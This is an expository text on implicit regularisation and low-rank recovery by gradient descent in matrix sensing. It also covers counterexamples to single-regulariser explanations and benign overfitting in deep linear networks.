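The theorem about Guess and Check in deep networks assumed that the measurements nearly preserve the size of every matrix of rank at most two. The restricted isometry property extends this assumption to other ranks. Measurements have this property at order k, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if for every matrix of rank at most k, the sum of its squared measurements lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times its squared Frobenius norm. Many matrices of higher rank may still have measurements that are all zero.

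If the hidden matrix W* has rank r and the property holds at order 2r, no other matrix of rank r fits all the measurements, by the same argument as in that theorem. Any procedure that returns an exact fit of rank r therefore finds W*.

Random measurements usually have this property. If the entries of each Aᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers, suitably scaled, then a constant multiple of r(d₁ + d₂)/δ² measurements of a d₁×d₂ matrix is enough for the property to hold at order r.

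In matrix completion, each observation reveals only a single entry, so guarantees need another condition called incoherence, which requires the singular vectors to be spread over many rows and columns. A 100×100 matrix with one nonzero entry has rank one but is as far from incoherent as possible. If 30% of its entries are visible, chosen at random, there is a 70% chance that the nonzero entry is hidden. All the visible entries are then zero, and no method can recover the hidden value. A 100×100 matrix of ones also has rank one, but each visible entry gives information about all the others.

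### Recovery from a small start

*Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017) contains the first general recovery theorem for gradient descent on a full-size factor. It uses the symmetric model W = UUᵀ, where U is d×d and starts at α times an orthogonal matrix. With about dr² Gaussian measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors and the spread of the singular values, gradient descent estimates the hidden rank-r matrix with squared error at most proportional to α√d. This error equals the expected squared error on a new Gaussian measurement.

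The proof compares training on the measurements with training on the whole matrix. If E = W − W* is the current error, the gradient with respect to W is proportional to Σ ⟨Aᵢ, E⟩Aᵢ. Making this sum close to E for every E would take more than d² measurements, but under the restricted isometry property it behaves like E whenever E has low rank. Starting from a small W keeps W close to low rank, so E is close to low rank too. Training then nearly follows the path it would take if every entry were known, and on that path the rank never needs to exceed r.

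Factorisation is essential to this argument. When gradient descent trains the entries of W directly, the first step already adds many small, wrong components, and nothing slows their growth. In the factorised model, small singular values grow slowly, so these components stay small for long enough.

The theorem covers a range of stopping times. For d = 100, α = 10⁻¹⁰ and equal nonzero singular values, the range is about 28/η to 10,000/η steps if the unknown constants are set to 1, where η is the step size. Li, Ma and Zhang found in experiments that the error stayed low during long runs, so precise early stopping seems unnecessary when the initialisation is very small.

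Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, extended the result to random starts and to factors of any width above the true rank. They divide training into three phases:

- The factor aligns with the leading directions of the data, as in power iteration.
- Its r leading singular values grow away from the saddle near zero, while the rest stay small.
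- The product matrix converges quickly to the hidden one, up to an error that shrinks with α.

Extra width shortens the alignment phase, because a wider random initialisation overlaps more with the directions to be learned. The number of training steps grows only with log(1/α), so reducing the initialisation scale α adds little training time.

However, the theorem may require an extremely small initialisation. Let κ be the ratio of the hidden matrix's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. For a full-width factor, the bound on α includes the multiplier (2κ)^(−6κ), which is about 2 × 10⁻²² at κ = 4 and 10⁻⁷⁸ at κ = 10. Gunasekar and colleagues' 2017 experiments recovered a rank-2 matrix from a starting norm of 10⁻⁴, so the condition is probably much stricter than recovery requires.

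In an ordinary two-layer network, the layers also have to stay roughly balanced. Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023), in *Implicit Balancing and Regularization*, observed that the imbalance grows early in training, then levels off at a small value. The imbalance stays almost constant when every entry is known. They proved that it remains small enough, especially in directions outside the hidden matrix, for gradient descent to recover a rectangular matrix from small random weights. The bound on the relative error is proportional to α^(3/5), so dividing α by 1,000 divides the bound by about 63.

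Alexander and colleagues relied on this theorem for their comparison with Guess and Check. They describe it as the only available result that formally guarantees good predictions, with high probability, for gradient descent with finite steps and a starting point chosen without looking at the data. The theorem covers two-layer linear networks and measurements that have the restricted isometry property.

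### How many measurements recovery needs

A d×d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom. Choosing r independent columns takes rd numbers, and each of the other d − r columns takes r more, as the coefficients of a combination of those. For a 20×20 matrix of rank 2, this gives 40 + 36 = 76, compared with 400 entries.

Minimising the nuclear norm requires a number of Gaussian measurements proportional to r(d₁ + d₂), which is close to this count. The theorems for gradient descent require many more, because δ must shrink as the rank and κ grow. In the two-layer theorem, δ can be at most a constant divided by κ³√r. The number of measurements required is proportional to 1/δ², so this bound on δ multiplies it by κ⁶r.

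The table applies the formulas to a 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank 2 with κ = 2. It sets all unknown constants to 1, so it compares only how the requirements scale.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Free numbers | r(2d − r) | 3,996 |
| Nuclear norm minimisation | 2rd | 4,000 |
| Gradient descent, symmetric model (Stöger and Soltanolkotabi) | κ⁴r²d | 64,000 |
| Gradient descent, two layers (Soltanolkotabi and colleagues) | 2κ⁶r²d | 512,000 |
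| All entries | d² | 1,000,000 |

For a 20×20 matrix with the same rank and κ, the two-layer formula gives 10,240 measurements, although 400 independent ones would determine every entry without any preference for low rank. On this scaling, the theorem explains recovery from incomplete data only for matrices with more than about 500 rows. The number of measurements required does not depend on the network's width, so adding parameters does not increase it.

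Stöger and Soltanolkotabi say that how little data is needed for a given rank is a major open problem. Every theorem they knew of for non-convex methods required the amount of data to grow at least with the square of the rank, while numerical evidence suggested that growth in proportion to the rank might be enough.

In 2026, Chou and colleagues measured how often training from a small initialisation recovers a 20×20 matrix of rank 2 from different numbers of Gaussian measurements. Networks with three and four layers succeeded with close to the minimum of 76 measurements. Two-layer networks needed considerably more, but still fewer than 400. Greater depth improved predictions in this experiment, which is consistent with singular values separating more sharply in deeper networks. However, no one has extended the recovery theorems beyond two layers, the depth that performed worst.

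The nuclear norm theorem for commuting measurements cannot explain this recovery either. At most 20 linearly independent symmetric 20×20 matrices can commute with one another, while even a rank-one matrix of that size has 39 free parameters.

### Guarantees that start near the answer

Other theorems assume that training begins close to the hidden matrix. *Convexity in Disguise* (2026) describes one for two-layer matrix sensing. If the restricted isometry property holds at order 2r and training starts in a small balanced region around the answer, gradient descent without a penalty multiplies the error by a factor below 1 at every step. A separate procedure can find such a starting point by computing a rough rank-r estimate from the data and splitting it into two balanced layers.

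Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, studied noisy measurements and layers wider than the true rank, with an added penalty on imbalance. When gradient descent starts near the true matrix, the error falls at least as fast as 1/t until it reaches a level set by the noise. The directions beyond the true rank slow convergence. Once the rest of the matrix is right, the size g of a component in one of these directions roughly follows dg/dt = −g², so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 900 units of time, and reducing it further to 0.0001 takes another 9,000. With layers of exactly the right width, there are no extra directions and convergence is much faster.

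The theorem requires at least about κ²k²(d₁ + d₂) measurements, where k is the width of the hidden layer. For a d×d matrix and a full-width network, this is more than 2d³, far more than the matrix's d² entries. The result therefore allows some extra width but does not cover full-width networks, where implicit regularisation is most needed to explain good predictions.

A similar approach works for data that are not simple measurements of a matrix. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) analysed latent factor models, in which a few hidden traits of each row and column determine the probability of each observation. One application is a table of which language models answered which questions correctly, where entries are missing because testing every model on every question would be expensive. Missing entries can create misleading local minima, so they defined a "region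 of incoherence and contraction" around the truth, inside which the loss has nearly the same curvature as it would with complete data.

Their method reaches this region with a spectral estimate and a refinement of its rows, then runs gradient descent. They prove that gradient descent stays inside the region without a penalty and converges to a statistically accurate solution. They call this implicit regularisation, but it differs from choosing low rank among all exact fits, because the model has only a few factors per row and column, which already limits the rank, and the first two steps have already found the right neighbourhood.

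### When the hidden entry is 0

All these guarantees assume that the hidden matrix has low rank. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), minimising the Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm and the rank fills in the missing entry with 0, 1 and 4 respectively. If the true entry is 0, the low-rank answer is the worst of the three.

This cannot be detected from the three visible entries, because a rank-one 2×2 matrix has three free numbers and can fit almost any three entries exactly. So finding a rank-one fit is no evidence that the true matrix has rank one.

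The best prediction depends on where such matrices come from. Suppose the hidden entry is 0 with probability p and 4 otherwise. The expected squared error is 16p for the low-rank answer (4), 9 − 8p for the nuclear norm answer (1) and 16(1 − p) for the Frobenius answer (0). Of the three, the low-rank answer is best if p is below 3/8, the nuclear norm answer if p is between 3/8 and 7/8, and the Frobenius answer if p is above 7/8. Training can't change p, because it is a property of the source of the data.

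The random-label experiment on CIFAR10 also shows, on a larger scale, that the training's bias, whatever it was, helped only when the labels had a structure to learn.

### Good predictions that no regulariser explains

Even if each problem needs its own regulariser, implicit regularisation could still explain good predictions wherever training produces them. Dauber and colleagues tested this idea in stochastic convex optimisation, where each example supplies a convex loss function and the goal is a low average loss on new examples. Under standard conditions on the losses and the step size, the expected excess loss of stochastic gradient descent after T examples is at most a constant divided by √T. Since this bound guarantees good predictions given enough examples, they could focus on whether a regulariser explains them.

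Their constructions build on a small example in which gradient descent does not find the nearest solution. Let A be the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, and let

f(w) = ½ min (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v), over all v in A,

where Σ has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). Every point of A minimises this function, and the one closest to the origin is (0, 1). Gradient flow from the origin first drifts sideways, because Σ mixes the two coordinates, and then moves straight up. Solving the equations gives an endpoint of about (0.19, 1).

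If we now replace A by the whole line through (0, 1) parallel to the first axis, and Σ by the identity, gradient flow ends at (0, 1). Both endpoints solve both problems, so if training always minimised the same function R, neither endpoint could have a lower value of R than the other, and the two values would be equal. A strictly convex R would then be smaller at their midpoint, which also solves both problems, so no strictly convex R can describe both runs. Dauber and colleagues extended the argument to every non-trivial regulariser that satisfies a mild continuity condition.

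A second construction allows the regulariser to depend on the data distribution. The parameters form many separate pairs, and each example pushes one pair in one of two directions, chosen at random. Both directions fit both kinds of example equally well. If the dimension is comparable to the number of examples, many pairs are pushed only once, and the random direction of that push determines where they end up. Two samples from the same distribution can therefore lead to solutions that are far apart but fit equally well, whereas a strongly convex regulariser would favour one particular solution.

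The last result covers any regulariser. It concerns the set of solutions whose training loss and penalty are no higher than those of the solution that training found. If the regulariser explained the good predictions, belonging to this set should guarantee them. In the construction, the set is so large that this guarantee fails with probability at least 1/10. A rule that picks an arbitrary perfect fit from the set can predict badly on some other convex problem.

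These results rule out a single regulariser for all problems, and a strongly convex one for every data distribution. They also rule out the claim that a low training loss and a low penalty always guarantee good predictions without further facts about the problem. They do not show that every solution in the set predicts badly on the original problem, and a regulariser may still explain good predictions on a narrower class of data. The constructions that allow the regulariser to depend on the data distribution need a dimension that grows with the number of training examples, although the first example needs only two dimensions. With enough training examples for a fixed dimension, every solution in the bounded domain has nearly the same loss on new data as on the training data, so no further bias is necessary.

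### Fitting noise without much harm

Deep linear networks can also predict well for reasons unrelated to the rank of the product matrix. In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training labels exactly but still predicts almost as well as possible. Chatterji and Long (2023), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, analysed benign overfitting for regression with more input features than examples.

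Let the rows of X be the inputs and the rows of Y the noisy targets, and let Θ be the transpose of the product matrix. An exact fit satisfies XΘ = Y. The part of Θ inside the span of the inputs is therefore

X†XΘ = X†Y,

which is the smallest-norm fit. This holds for every exact fit, whatever the depth, the start or the training method. In their setting the label noise affects the prediction error only through this part, so depth can neither reduce nor increase the harm from fitting the noise. Training can change only the part perpendicular to the inputs.

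Whether the noise does much harm depends on the inputs. Suppose k features have variance 1 and the other d − k have a small variance ε. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the noise error for each output is

k/n + (n/(d − k)),

where n is the number of examples. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and d = 100,000, both terms are about 0.01. With d = 2,000, the second term would be about 0.5. The weak features absorb the noise in the training labels, and with so many of them, a new input is nearly perpendicular to the pattern that absorbed it. A separate error from shrinking the true signal is small if ε(d − k)/n is small.

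The second term is small because the weak features have a high effective rank, which here measures how evenly the variance of the inputs is spread. The product matrix Θ can predict well without having low rank. Suppose the true map has rank one and ten outputs, with independent noise in each output. With at least ten examples, Y then has rank ten. An exact fit requires XΘ = Y, and XΘ cannot have a higher rank than Θ, so every exact fit has rank ten.

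In simulations with 100 examples and three layers, Chatterji and Long found that the trained network approached the smallest-norm fit when either the first or the last layer started near zero. Larger initial weights increased the error by adding a random component perpendicular to the training inputs. Neither their bounds nor their simulations showed any benefit from depth. They point out that this conclusion is specific to squared loss, since the identity above need not hold for other losses.

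### Whether natural data share the bias

The best reply to these counterexamples is that real tasks are not arbitrary. Chou and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. They argue that a bias towards low complexity can explain why a network with many parameters predicts well in a given application, provided that the process behind the data also has low complexity. Razin and Cohen go further and suggest that suitable notions of rank may be key to explaining generalisation in deep learning.

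In the 2017 experiments on film ratings, training a product of two matrices predicted held-out ratings far better than training the matrix directly. A match between the low-rank bias and the data could explain this, since tastes in films plausibly depend on a few shared factors, which would make the table of ratings close to low rank. But a good result on one data set does not show whether the improvement came from this match or from other advantages of the method. The explanation is also harder to apply to ReLU networks, because training does not always lead to low-rank weights, even when they would fit the data.

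Larger data sets can provide evidence of whether they have low-rank structure. A 20×20 matrix of rank 2 has 76 free numbers, so if such a matrix fits 300 visible entries, more than 200 of them act as checks. Such a fit would be very unlikely if the entries had no low-rank structure. It supports predictions for the hidden entries only if those entries follow the same pattern as the visible ones. Huang and Gu assume that every entry has the same chance of being visible, but people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like, so their missing ratings may differ systematically from the visible ones.

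A stronger test would vary the data and the bias separately. Researchers could build matrices with the same size, norm and number of visible entries but different ranks, then train on each from small and large initial weights until the training error is equally low. If predictions are good because the bias towards low rank matches the data, small initial weights should help most when the hidden matrix has low rank, and the advantage should shrink or reverse as the rank rises. An advantage that stayed the same at every rank would point to another cause.

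For natural data, researchers would need to measure the structure before training. The language model table is a good candidate for this, because they can run the missing tests later. They could compute the singular values of one complete table, predict from them how much a low-rank bias should help on similar tables, and check that prediction on entries no one has yet collected. Razin's penalty for convolutional networks, which counteracts the implicit bias, improved predictions on tasks with long-range interactions, as one would expect if a bias helps only when it matches the data.
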